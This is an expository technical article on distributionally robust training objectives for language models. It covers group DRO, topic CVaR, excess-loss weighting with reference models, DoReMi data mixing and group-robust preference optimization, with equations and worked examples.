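# Distributionally robust objectives in language model data mixing and preference alignment

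## What worst-case training means and where language models use it

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) methods train a model to minimize its loss on the worst case among a set of possible data distributions. Ordinary training minimizes average loss over a single distribution, so a model can score well overall and still do badly on texts or people that make up a small part of the data. Researchers have applied DRO to language models in pretraining, to decide how much of each kind of text a model learns from, and in alignment, to fit a model to groups of people who prefer different answers. Whether it helps depends heavily on how researchers define the groups of texts or people and how they measure loss.

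### Log loss, perplexity and the mixture of domains

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the text so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the opening "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", after which "blue" or "clear" is likely and "refrigerator" is not. Training pushes up the probability of whichever token really came next. For a model $p_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, the log loss on the token $x_j$ is

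$$\ell_j(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1}).$$

With natural logarithms, loss is measured in nats. If the next word was "clear" and the model had given it a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39 nats; at a probability of 0.01, it is 4.61. The average over all tokens of a text is the model's raw loss on that text. Papers often report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of that average. A perplexity of 32 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were picking among 32 equally likely tokens. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because "blue" and "clear" are both reasonable ways to continue. This is called the irreducible loss, and it varies considerably between kinds of text.

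A training corpus is a mixture of such kinds, or domains. The main example in *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) is The Pile, a public 800-gigabyte corpus with 22 domains. By default, about 9% of its tokens come from Wikipedia, 4% from the code site GitHub and 0.3% from PhilPapers, an archive of philosophy papers. These shares are called domain weights, and they sum to 1. The makers of The Pile chose the weights by judgement. The developers of GLaM and PaLM, two earlier Google models, tuned theirs on the tasks they wanted the model to do well. According to Xie and colleagues, such tuning can require training thousands of models and risks producing a mixture that suits only those tasks.

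The choice affects how well a model handles text that makes up a small share of its training data. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, trained one model on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses and another on a mixture of 10% Yelp reviews and 90% newswire, then tested both on reviews. The first had a perplexity of 32 and the second 43, a difference of about 0.30 nats per token. The news text made the model worse at reviews because training on the average loss over the mixture devotes little of the model's capacity to a tenth of the data.

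### From the average to the worst case

Suppose the data fall into $m$ groups named in advance, group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the data, and $L_g(\theta)$ is the raw loss on it. Average-loss training solves

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{g=1}^m p_g\, L_g(\theta).$$

DRO replaces the single data distribution with an ambiguity set $\mathcal{Q}$, the set of distributions that the model might face in use, and minimizes the largest expected loss over that set:

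$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta; x)].$$

Everything then hangs on $\mathcal{Q}$. If it contains every distribution over the training examples, the worst one consists of the single hardest example. In a large text corpus that is probably garbage, and Oren and colleagues illustrate the danger with an ungrammatical sentence whose probability a too-cautious objective drives up. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, work with a narrower set that contains only mixtures of the $m$ groups, in any proportions. The loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so no mixture can have a higher loss than the worst group by itself. The objective therefore reduces to

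$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta),$$

which is group DRO.

The two objectives can select different models. In an invented example, two groups make up 90% and 10% of the data. Model A has losses of 2.0 and 4.0 on them, and model B has losses of 2.3 and 3.0. The average loss is 2.20 for A and 2.37 for B, so average-loss training selects A. The worst group loss is 4.0 for A and 3.0 for B, so group DRO selects B, although B's loss on the large group is 0.3 nats higher.

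If the training losses carry over to new data, B's expected loss will not exceed 3.0 on any mixture of the two groups. This guarantee covers only groups that someone has defined. If the groups are countries, the objective does not protect a minority within one country, because the minority's losses are averaged into the national average, as they were into the global average before.

### Group DRO as a game

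Taking the maximum literally makes for awkward training, since only the currently worst group would influence the model, and which group that is may change from one step to the next. The usual way out is to write the maximum as a choice of weights $q_g$ that are non-negative and sum to 1:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{g=1}^m q_g\, L_g(\theta).$$

This is a two-player game. One player sets the weights so as to make the weighted loss large, while the other adjusts the model to make it small. Nemirovski, Juditsky and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Stochastic Approximation Approach to Stochastic Programming*, worked out how to solve problems of this form from random samples, long before anyone applied the method to language models. Each round has two moves. The weights rise multiplicatively with loss,

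$$q_g^{\text{new}} = \frac{q_g \exp(\eta L_g)}{\sum_{k} q_k \exp(\eta L_k)},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size, and then the model takes an ordinary gradient step down the newly weighted loss.

For example, two groups might start with weights of 0.5 each and losses of 0.5 and 0.1, with a step size of 1. The first weight becomes $0.5 \times e^{0.5} \approx 0.824$ and the second $0.5 \times e^{0.1} \approx 0.553$. Dividing both by their sum, 1.377, gives new weights of about 0.60 and 0.40. If the losses stayed fixed, the ratio between the weights would grow by a factor of $e^{0.4} \approx 1.49$ in every round, and after ten rounds the first group would hold 98% of the weight. Normally the first group's loss falls, because the model now learns mostly from that group. When the weights and losses stop changing, all groups that still carry weight have the same loss, and no other group has a higher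 one.

Losses of 3.5 and 3.1 would have produced the same new weights, because only the difference between the losses matters. A group whose text is inherently unpredictable therefore gains weight just as a group the model has learned poorly does. To address this, several later methods use excess loss, which is the raw loss minus a reference model's loss.

Sagawa and colleagues adapted the procedure to neural networks. At each step, their algorithm picks a group at random and draws an example from it. It then raises that group's weight according to the loss, rescales all the weights, and multiplies the model's gradient step by the group's new weight. This adds less than 5% to the running time. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm by Oren and colleagues, which switched directly to the worst-performing topics in each round, was unstable in some settings.

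In the version of Nemirovski and colleagues, the expected error shrinks with the square root of the number of steps and grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups, so it is only a little larger for a few dozen domains than for two. The version that uses one group at a time has a looser bound, roughly proportional to the number of groups. Both results apply to the model parameters averaged over all rounds, and both require a convex loss, which has no suboptimal local minima where training could get stuck. Neural network losses are not convex, so only experiments can show whether group DRO works on them.

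Early evidence supported worst-case training, at least for classifiers. Sagawa and colleagues compared average-loss training, uniform sampling (drawing equally from every group) and group DRO on three tasks: telling waterbirds from landbirds against misleading backgrounds, recognizing hair colour in celebrity photographs, and judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. For each method, they tuned the regularization, which limits how closely a model may fit its training data.

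| Accuracy on the worst group (%) | Average-loss training | Uniform sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (Waterbirds) | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Hair colour (CelebA) | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points compared with average-loss training. On the two image tasks, uniform sampling across groups brought most of the gain, and the adaptive weights made a large difference only on the sentence pairs. So if a method for language models beats average-loss training but has not been compared with uniform sampling, its gain may not come from adaptive weights. Reweighting stops helping once a model fits all its training data, because a model with zero loss everywhere is already optimal for both the average and the worst case.

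### Learning from preferences

Pretraining leaves a model that continues text. To turn it into one that gives answers people like, developers commonly collect comparisons: an annotator sees a prompt $x$ with two answers and marks the better one, $y_w$, and the worse one, $y_l$. The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), assumes that some hidden reward $r(x,y)$ lies behind these choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference in reward,

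$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards mean a coin toss, and a lead of 1 means that the better answer wins 73% of the time. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, which is again a log loss, now per comparison. They then train the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy and the symbol $\pi$, to earn high reward without straying far from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the reference policy:

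$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference policy's, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Without this term, the policy would drift towards odd answers on which the reward model is no longer accurate.

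This second stage is expensive and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around it. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The sign $\propto$ leaves out the rescaling factor $Z(x)$, which is a sum over all possible answers, far too many to compute. But one can turn the relation round and express the reward through the policy: it equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for that answer, plus a term $\beta \log Z(x)$ that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels.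 What is left is a loss that involves nothing except the policy, the reference policy and the comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

This is direct preference optimization (DPO). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists much simpler implementation and more stable training among DPO's advantages over RLHF. A gradient step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, more strongly when the policy ranks the pair incorrectly. At the start of training, the policy is the same as the reference policy, so every comparison has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats regardless of who made it.

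Both routes average over all annotators, so the preferences of a minority can have almost no effect on what the model produces. Suppose that 80% of annotators always prefer answer A and 20% always prefer B. The fitted reward of A then exceeds that of B by $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. If the reference policy gives the two answers equal probability, the optimal policy is $4^{1/\beta}$ times as likely to produce A as B. With $\beta = 1$ that ratio is four to one, the same as the split among the annotators. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is about a million to one, so the policy almost never produces B.

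### Two uses

In data mixing, the groups are texts and the output is a set of weights. DoReMi runs group DRO on a small model only to find domain weights for a larger one. This goes beyond the purpose of group DRO, and the theory supports it only partly. Sagawa and colleagues proved that with a convex loss, the worst-case solution is also optimal for ordinary training on some fixed mixture of the distributions in the ambiguity set. For non-convex losses, they constructed a counterexample with two data points, where the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6 and ordinary training has a worst-case loss of 1.0 under every weighting. So weights from a robust training run need not make the next model robust, and the only way to find out is to train that model.

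In alignment, the groups are often people, such as annotators from one country, and the product is the policy itself. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the average loss in DPO with the largest group loss. Other methods keep separate reward models and use a max-min objective, which chooses the policy that maximizes the lowest group reward. Groups can also be tasks, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, or topics, such as mathematics and chemistry.

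Groups of people can have conflicting preferences, a difficulty that mostly does not arise with text sources. Given enough capacity and data, a model can improve on Wikipedia and GitHub at once, but a policy that is not given the user's group as input cannot satisfy two groups who want opposite answers to the same prompt. Suppose one group always prefers A and the other always prefers B. Any shift towards A lowers the first group's DPO loss and raises the second's above 0.69, and a shift towards B does the reverse. The smallest possible worst-group loss is therefore 0.69, and the policy reaches it by keeping the reference policy's odds between the two answers, as if nobody had expressed a preference.

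## Topic CVaR: why worst-case language modelling needs excess loss

Group DRO on raw loss gives more weight to groups whose text is hard to predict, whether or not the model could still improve on them. Oren and colleagues ran into this problem with language models, and their method, topic CVaR, subtracts an estimate of the irreducible loss from each group's raw loss. Several later methods subtract other estimates, and their results depend heavily on how good the estimate is.

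### From the worst sentences to the worst topics

CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, a measure from finance: the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. Applied to single sentences, it corresponds to the ambiguity set

$$\mathcal{Q}_\alpha = \{\, q : \alpha\, q(x) \le p(x) \ \text{for every sentence } x \,\},$$

where $p$ is the training distribution. No sentence may become more than $1/\alpha$ times as common as it was in training. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the worst case is the fifth of the corpus on which the model has the highest loss. With $\alpha = 1$, only the training distribution itself is left, and the objective is ordinary average loss.

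The hardest fifth of a corpus still contains much of its low-quality text. Oren and colleagues illustrate the danger with a toy language of six sentences, one of which is ungrammatical and almost never occurs. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the model with the best worst-case performance gives all six sentences the same probability.

Topic CVaR therefore lets the mixture of topics vary but keeps the distribution of text within each topic fixed, so a garbled sentence can gain weight only if its whole topic does. The set contains every topic distribution $q$ with $\alpha\, q(z) \le p(z)$ for each topic $z$. The parameter $\alpha$ limits how far the mixture can shift. With $\alpha = 0.2$, for example, a topic that makes up 5% of the data can receive at most 25% of the weight. If $\alpha$ is no larger than the share of the smallest topic, the limit has no effect and topic CVaR is the same as group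 DRO.

Sentences in a large corpus rarely have topic labels, so Oren and colleagues inferred topics with latent Dirichlet allocation, which clusters words that tend to occur together. They then assigned each sentence to its most probable topic. They used ten topics because that number gave stable clusters of similar sentences.

### Raw loss and excess loss in a two-domain example

Restricting the set to topics does not solve the problem of unpredictable text. Suppose that domain A is uniform over four sentences and domain B always produces a fifth. A perfect model of A has a loss of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats per sentence, and a perfect model of B has a loss of zero. A single model has to cover both domains without knowing which one the next sentence will come from. Let it place a share $w$ of its probability on A, spread evenly over the four sentences, and the remaining $1-w$ on B's sentence.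 Its losses are

$$L_A = \ln\frac{4}{w}, \qquad L_B = \ln\frac{1}{1-w}.$$

A higher $w$ lowers the loss on A and raises the loss on B, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. They are equal at $w = 0.8$, where every sentence has probability 0.2 and both losses are $\ln 5$. Excess loss subtracts $\ln 4$ from the loss on A and nothing from the loss on B. The excess losses are equal at $w = 0.5$, where both are $\ln 2$.

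| Objective | $w$ | Raw loss on A | Raw loss on B | Excess loss on A | Excess loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal raw loss | 0.8 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| Equal excess loss | 0.5 | 2.08 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When its raw losses on A and B are equal, the model is nearly optimal on A but far from optimal on B, even though B is trivially easy to predict. A receives four fifths of the probability only because it is more varied.

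The same calculation works for any number of domains that share no sentences. If $H_g$ is the irreducible loss of domain $g$, equalizing raw loss gives each domain a share proportional to $e^{H_g}$, and the exponential makes the shares extremely unequal for realistic text. If news is half a nat per token harder to predict than reviews and sentences have 20 tokens, the irreducible losses differ by 10 nats per sentence, and news gets about 22,000 times the share of reviews in the toy model. Equalizing excess loss gives every domain the same share, as uniform sampling does. Adaptive weights can improve on uniform sampling only through factors that the example leaves out, such as text shared between domains, limited capacity, or domains that take longer to learn.

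For a topic with distribution $p_z$, the excess loss over a perfect model is a KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_z}\big[\log p_z(x) - \log p_\theta(x)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(p_z \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

Topic CVaR minimizes the largest weighted average of these divergences that the set allows. Ordinary training also minimizes a KL divergence, between the whole training distribution and the model, but the entropy of the data is then a single constant that doesn't affect the minimization. In the worst-case objective, each topic has its own entropy, and leaving the entropies out can change which topic is worst. Excess loss is a form of regret, the difference between a model's loss and the lowest loss it could have had.

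### The bigram baseline and the training algorithm

The true entropy of a topic is unknown, so Oren and colleagues estimated it by fitting a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it, to each topic and taking the model's average loss. Bigram models are crude, and a transformer can easily have a lower loss, so the estimated excess loss may be negative. This is not a problem as long as the bigram model overestimates the entropy of every topic by about the same amount, since only the differences between topics matter.

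Training alternates between updating the topic weights and updating the model, as in group DRO, but the weights change more abruptly. The algorithm keeps a running average of each topic's excess loss. At every step it goes through the topics from the highest average to the lowest and gives each one the most weight that the set allows, $p(z)/\alpha$, until the weights add up to 1. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2 and three topics make up 10%, 30% and 60% of the data, with excess losses of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The 10% topic receives its maximum of 0.5. The 30% topic could receive up to 1.5 but gets the remaining 0.5, and the 60% topic gets nothing. The algorithm then multiplies each sentence's gradient by its topic's weight divided by its topic's share of the data, which is 5, 1.7 and 0 for the three topics.

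To limit the instability of such sudden switches, Oren and colleagues never set $\alpha$ below 0.2 in training, even when the test topic made up less than a fifth of the corpus. They also kept every multiplier at 0.1 or more, so that no topic dropped out completely, and weighted recent losses more heavily in the running averages.

### Yelp reviews in a newswire corpus

Every training corpus in the main experiment contained the same 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews, plus a varying amount of newswire. When Yelp made up 10% of the corpus, the other 4.5 million sentences were news. A method that handles the news text well should predict unseen Yelp sentences equally well whatever the amount of news.

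Without any newswire, topic CVaR and average-loss training performed equally well. Adding news, up to 30% of the corpus, helped a little. Once Yelp made up less than 40%, the average-loss model's perplexity on reviews rose steeply. At 10% Yelp, the added news had raised that perplexity by 11 points, and topic CVaR's was 5.5 points lower, which recovers about half of the increase. Stopping average-loss training when it performed best on Yelp text did not help much. Replacing the ten inferred topics with the true labels, Yelp and news, improved results only slightly, so the clustering was good enough for this task.

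Topic CVaR also lowered perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which resemble restaurant reviews but did not appear in training. No guarantee covers this case, because hotel reviews are not a mixture of the training topics.

Oren and colleagues also tested the method without each of its two main ingredients, topics and the baseline. Without topics, the worst case could consist of any sentences, and perplexity on Yelp exceeded 80 for every mixture, about twice the worst result from average-loss training. Without the baseline, the model concentrated almost entirely on newswire, which has higher entropy, and its advantage on reviews shrank as the Yelp share fell. This effect is in the same direction as in the two-domain example. The choice of $\alpha$ mattered less, since a wrong value raised perplexity by only 2 to 3 points.

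Oren and colleagues did not compare topic CVaR with uniform sampling from the ten topics, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from adaptive weights. The gain was also uneven within the Yelp reviews. Topic CVaR gave higher probabilities than average-loss training did to typical sentences about food portions and friendly staff. Average-loss training did better on sentences that read more like news, including one about a girlfriend's accident and others about addresses and locations. There are only a few examples, but they suggest that less typical reviews did worse even though the average for reviews improved.

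### How a bad reference misleads

Any practical reference model has some avoidable loss $e_g$ on group $g$, so its total loss there is $H_g + e_g$, where $H_g$ is the loss of a perfect model. The main model's estimated excess loss is therefore its true excess loss minus $e_g$. If $e_g$ is the same for all groups, it cancels when groups are compared. If the reference is especially poor on one group, the main model appears to have little left to learn there, and the group loses weight.

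In the two-domain example, suppose the reference models A perfectly but gives B's only sentence a probability of a quarter. Its loss is then $\ln 4$ on both domains, so subtracting it doesn't change how they compare, and $w$ goes back to 0.8, its value under raw loss. If the reference gave B's sentence a probability of one sixteenth, $w$ would rise further, to 0.94, so using a poor reference can be worse than using raw loss.

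This error is most likely on rare domains, where worst-case training is most needed. A reference model trained on the ordinary mixture has seen little of these domains, so it probably models them poorly, and the excess loss then understates how much the main model could still learn. A low excess loss on a small group can therefore mean either that the main model performs well on the group or that both models perform badly. In preference data, a high loss may also come from noisy labels.

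The bigram baseline partly avoids the problem because each topic has its own bigram model, so rare topics do not compete with common ones for capacity. But a bigram model looks back only one word, so it misses longer-range patterns. It probably overestimates entropy more for source code, where a variable name may recur many lines later, than for short reviews. Code would then receive too little weight.

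### A reference of the same size

Another option is to train a reference model with the same architecture as the model that learns the weights. The excess loss then measures how far the model is behind what a network of its size has achieved with some standard mixture. DoReMi uses such a reference, and Xie and colleagues tested its contribution in an ablation. *ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) reports a more detailed ablation in robotics. It mixes demonstrations for robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The 9,500 demonstrations fall into seven domains, including door opening, peg insertion and table wiping.

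They trained a reference with 15 million parameters on a uniform mixture and then a second model of the same size on excess loss, with weights that rise multiplicatively as in group DRO. To keep the weights spread out, they added an entropy term to the objective:

$$\min_\theta \max_q \; \sum_g q_g\, \big(L_g(\theta) - L_g(\theta_{\text{ref}})\big) \; - \; \lambda \sum_g q_g \log q_g .$$

For fixed excess losses $d_g$, the maximizing weights are proportional to $e^{d_g/\lambda}$. With their setting of $\lambda = 0.1$, a domain whose excess loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets 2.7 times the weight. Without the entropy term, all the weight can go to a single domain.

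Sima and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter policies using the resulting weights and tested them on real robots. The last column below gives the entropy of the weights, which is $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$ when all seven are equal.

| Source of the weights | Average success (%) | Success in the worst domain (%) | Entropy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform mixing | 68.4 | 51.4 | 1.95 |
| ProMix without the reference | 72.4 | 54.2 | 0.82 |
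| ProMix without the entropy term | 73.8 | 48.7 | 0.31 |
| ProMix | 76.2 | 68.5 | 1.24 |

Removing the reference lowered performance in the worst domain by 14.3 points, even though that variant trained for 50% more steps. According to Sima and colleagues, the weights then moved to the noisiest demonstrations, where no policy could do much better. They mainly credit the entropy term with preventing collapse onto a single domain. Without that term, the worst domain did worse than under uniform mixing, so excess loss alone was not enough to protect it.

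This is good evidence that raw loss is a poor guide when some domains are noisy, although it comes from one robot dataset and the effect may differ in size for text. The uniform mixture also gave the reference model a reasonable chance to learn the small domains. Sima and colleagues acknowledge that the entropy term reduces but does not eliminate the risk of collapse when the reference model fails badly on a domain.

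### A reference from a scaling law

Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Sheared LLaMA*, estimated the reference loss without training a reference model. They cut LLaMA2-7B down to 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters by removing layers and other components, then continued training to recover the lost performance. Pruning hurt some domains more than others. With the usual data mixture, the pruned model soon had a lower loss on GitHub code than they expected for its size, but its loss on C4, a large collection of web text, remained too high.

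Their expectation came from a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}.$$

The three LLaMA2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, were all trained on two trillion tokens, so the last term is the same for each. That leaves three unknowns per domain: the constant $E + B/D^b$, the factor $A$ and the exponent $a$. Xia and colleagues fitted these to the three measured losses and used the fit to predict the loss of a hypothetical LLaMA2 with 1.3 billion parameters, which was 0.75 nats per token on GitHub and 2.13 on C4. On raw loss, C4 would therefore look nearly three times as bad as GitHub, even for a model that exactly matched the predicted loss on both.

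The loading rule, called dynamic batch loading, compares the model's validation loss $\ell_g$ with this target $\ell_g^{\text{ref}}$ at regular intervals. It then updates the domain weights as group DRO does, with a step size of 1 and with the following gap in place of the raw loss:

$$\Delta_g = \max\big(\ell_g - \ell_g^{\text{ref}},\, 0\big).$$

Small gaps add up over the 128 updates of the main training phase. If a domain stayed 0.02 nats above its target throughout, its weight would grow by a factor of about 13 relative to that of a domain at its target. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the share of C4 rose from 15.0% to 49.2%, while that of the question-and-answer site StackExchange fell from 2.0% to 1.0%. The gaps to the targets became nearly equal across domains, and the model did better on downstream tasks than one trained with the original proportions.

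The approach takes little compute because it only requires evaluating existing models. However, it fits three unknowns to three measurements, which leaves no data to check the fit, and it extrapolates well below the smallest model measured. Xia and colleagues warn that the prediction may be biased. Because the rule ignores negative gaps, an error shared by all domains no longer cancels. If all targets were too easy, every domain would soon reach its target and the weights would stop changing.

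When a domain reaches its target loss early, its share of the training data can shrink sharply. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, GitHub's share fell from 4.5% to 0.8%. The model was on target for GitHub loss but was not competitive at programming. It solved 9.2% of the problems in the HumanEval test within five attempts, compared with 14.6% for Pythia-2.8B and 20.1% for OpenLLaMA-3B-v2, models of similar size trained on more code. These models differ in other ways, but Xia and colleagues also point to the small amount of code in their model's training data.

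When no family of models is available for fitting a scaling law, the losses of the original seven-billion-parameter model can serve as targets. This worked slightly less well overall, and the share of problems solved dropped to 5.5%. A small model cannot match a larger one everywhere, and how much of the gap is due to size varies between domains.

### Single examples and tokens

Excess loss can also be computed for individual examples, without groups. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) developed RHO-LOSS, mainly for image classifiers, in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*. At every step, the method draws a large batch of candidates and trains only on the 10% with the highest excess loss. Apart from sampling noise, this is CVaR over single examples with $\alpha = 0.1$. Oren and colleagues had rejected arbitrary sets of sentences because the worst ones are garbage. Using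 a separate reference loss for each example mostly excludes garbage, because the reference model cannot predict it either.

The derivation starts from a different goal, which is to find the training example that would most reduce the loss on a holdout set. By Bayes' rule, learning from an example improves prediction of the holdout set by as much as learning from the holdout set improves prediction of the example. The second improvement is much easier to estimate. It is the current model's loss on the example minus the loss of a model that has also learned from the holdout set. Mindermann and colleagues replaced this second model with a small one that they could train once, on the holdout set alone, and reuse.

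RHO-LOSS had a very large advantage over raw loss when labels were noisy. When Mindermann and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, training reached 28% accuracy with selection by raw loss, 85% with uniform sampling and 91% with RHO-LOSS. Even a quite weak reference model, with only 62% accuracy, sped up the training of much better models on Clothing-1M, a set of web images with many wrong labels. A wrong label has a high loss under weak and strong references alike, so a weak reference can still be used to identify it.

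In another experiment, a fifth of the classes in an image set supplied 80% of the examples. Selection by raw loss favoured the rare classes, whereas RHO-LOSS chose them somewhat less often than uniform sampling did, because the reference model had seen few examples of them and had a high loss on them. This is the failure described above. Mindermann and colleagues suggest training the reference model on balanced data when all groups matter equally, but they did not test this.

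RHO-LOSS has so far disappointed in language model pretraining. One obstacle, described in *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023), is that both the main model and the reference must process every candidate before the main model trains on the selected few. With ten candidates for each selected example, the main model's share of this work alone takes about three times as much compute as the training step. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) pretrained the language model BERT with a fixed budget of computing time. RHO-LOSS did not reach a lower validation loss than ordinary training on any of three datasets. After 24 hours it scored 77.8 on the GLUE language tests, compared with 78.3 for ordinary training, a difference within the noise. RHO-LOSS did no better than ordinary training even when they excluded the time spent selecting examples.

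Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, reported much larger gains by selecting individual tokens. They tracked token losses while a 1.1-billion-parameter model continued training on mathematical web pages. Loss was low from the start for about half of the tokens and fell clearly for only 26%. It stayed high throughout for another 11%, probably because those tokens are inherently unpredictable. Their method gives the model the full text but computes the training loss only on the 60% of tokens with the highest excess loss, or 70% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Compared with ordinary training, average accuracy on nine mathematics and science tests rose from 21.6% to 38.1% for the smaller model and from 55.8% to 66.2% for the larger one.

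Most of this gain probably comes from the reference. Lin and colleagues trained it on half a billion tokens of carefully chosen mathematics, some of it written by GPT models, which the ordinary training runs in the comparison did not use. When they trained the reference on the same web pages as the main model, and scored tokens by the reference's own loss and uncertainty, the gain shrank to between 1.5 and 3.3 points on a slightly smaller set of tests. With a curated reference, excess loss partly measures how closely a text resembles the curated material. This is useful when the target is school mathematics, but when training a general model, some ways of writing can score low only because the reference was not trained on them.

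## DoReMi: setting pretraining mixtures with a small robust model

DoReMi, short for Domain Reweighting with Minimax Optimization, runs group DRO on a small language model to choose the mix of training data for a much larger one. Xie and colleagues reported in 2023 that the domain weights it chose for The Pile let a large model match the accuracy of ordinary training in well under half the steps. However, the small models often failed at the worst-case objective, so it is unclear whether robustness explains why the weights help.

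### From a small model to a large one

The method takes three training runs:

1. A small reference model learns from an initial mixture in the ordinary way. For The Pile, Xie and colleagues used the default domain weights.
2. A proxy model of the same size and architecture learns by group DRO on its excess loss over the reference model. The algorithm records the domain weights at every step and returns their average.
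3. The main model learns in the ordinary way from data sampled according to these averaged weights.

In the main experiment, the reference and proxy models each had 280 million parameters, and the main model had 8 billion. Training the two small models took 8% as much compute as training the main model.

DoReMi discards its robust model after the second run and keeps only the domain weights, whereas Topic CVaR keeps the robust model itself. Training DoReMi's main model therefore requires no reference model and no change to the training code. The drawback is that, for neural networks, no theorem justifies transferring the domain weights from the proxy to the main model, even when the two are the same size.

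### One step of the proxy run

The proxy run begins with equal weights, $q_g = 1/m$ for each of the $m$ domains. At every step, the algorithm samples a minibatch of 512 sequences of up to 1,024 tokens uniformly across domains, which gives about 23 sequences from each of The Pile's 22 domains. Because the sampling doesn't depend on the current weights, even a domain with almost no weight supplies enough text to estimate its loss.

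The algorithm then compares the proxy with the reference model token by token. If the minibatch contains $n_g$ tokens from domain $g$, the score of that domain is

$$\lambda_g = \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{j=1}^{n_g} \max\big(\ell_j(\theta) - \ell_j(\theta_{\text{ref}}),\; 0\big).$$

This is the average excess loss, except that every negative token counts as zero. The scores enter the usual exponential update, followed by a smoothing step:

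$$q_g^{\text{new}} = (1-c)\,\frac{q_g\, e^{\eta \lambda_g}}{\sum_k q_k\, e^{\eta \lambda_k}} + \frac{c}{m}.$$

The step size $\eta$ is 1. The smoothing parameter $c$ is 0.0001 in the preprint and 0.001 in the conference version, and Xie and colleagues did not tune $\eta$ or $c$ extensively. With the smaller $c$ and 22 domains, no weight can fall below about 0.0000045. This floor matters because the multiplicative update could never raise a weight of exactly zero. A domain at the floor whose score is 0.1 higher than the leading domain's reaches the same weight in about 120 steps.

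Finally, the proxy takes a gradient step, with each domain's average loss multiplied by its new weight. The reference model's loss on each token is fixed, so it drops out of the gradient and affects the proxy only through the weights.

After $T$ steps, the algorithm returns the average weights,

$$\bar q_g = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} q_g^{(t)}.$$

The averaging follows Nemirovski and colleagues. In a blog post about the method, Xie and colleagues also give the practical reason that the average summarizes how important each domain was throughout training. The main model gets the same mixture at every step, so any order in which the proxy learned the domains is lost.

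DoReMi probably gives more weight to easy text in its first steps. A newly initialized model spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so its loss is about 12.5 nats on every domain. The excess loss is then 12.5 minus the trained reference model's loss. This difference is largest on the text that the reference model predicts best. If the reference loss is 2.2 on one domain and 2.4 on another, the ratio of the first domain's weight to the second's grows by a factor of 1.22 per step, or about 150 over 25 steps. This is consistent with Xie and colleagues' observation that some domains had very high weights at the start and lost them within the first 50,000 of 200,000 steps.

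### Clipping turns noise into apparent room to improve

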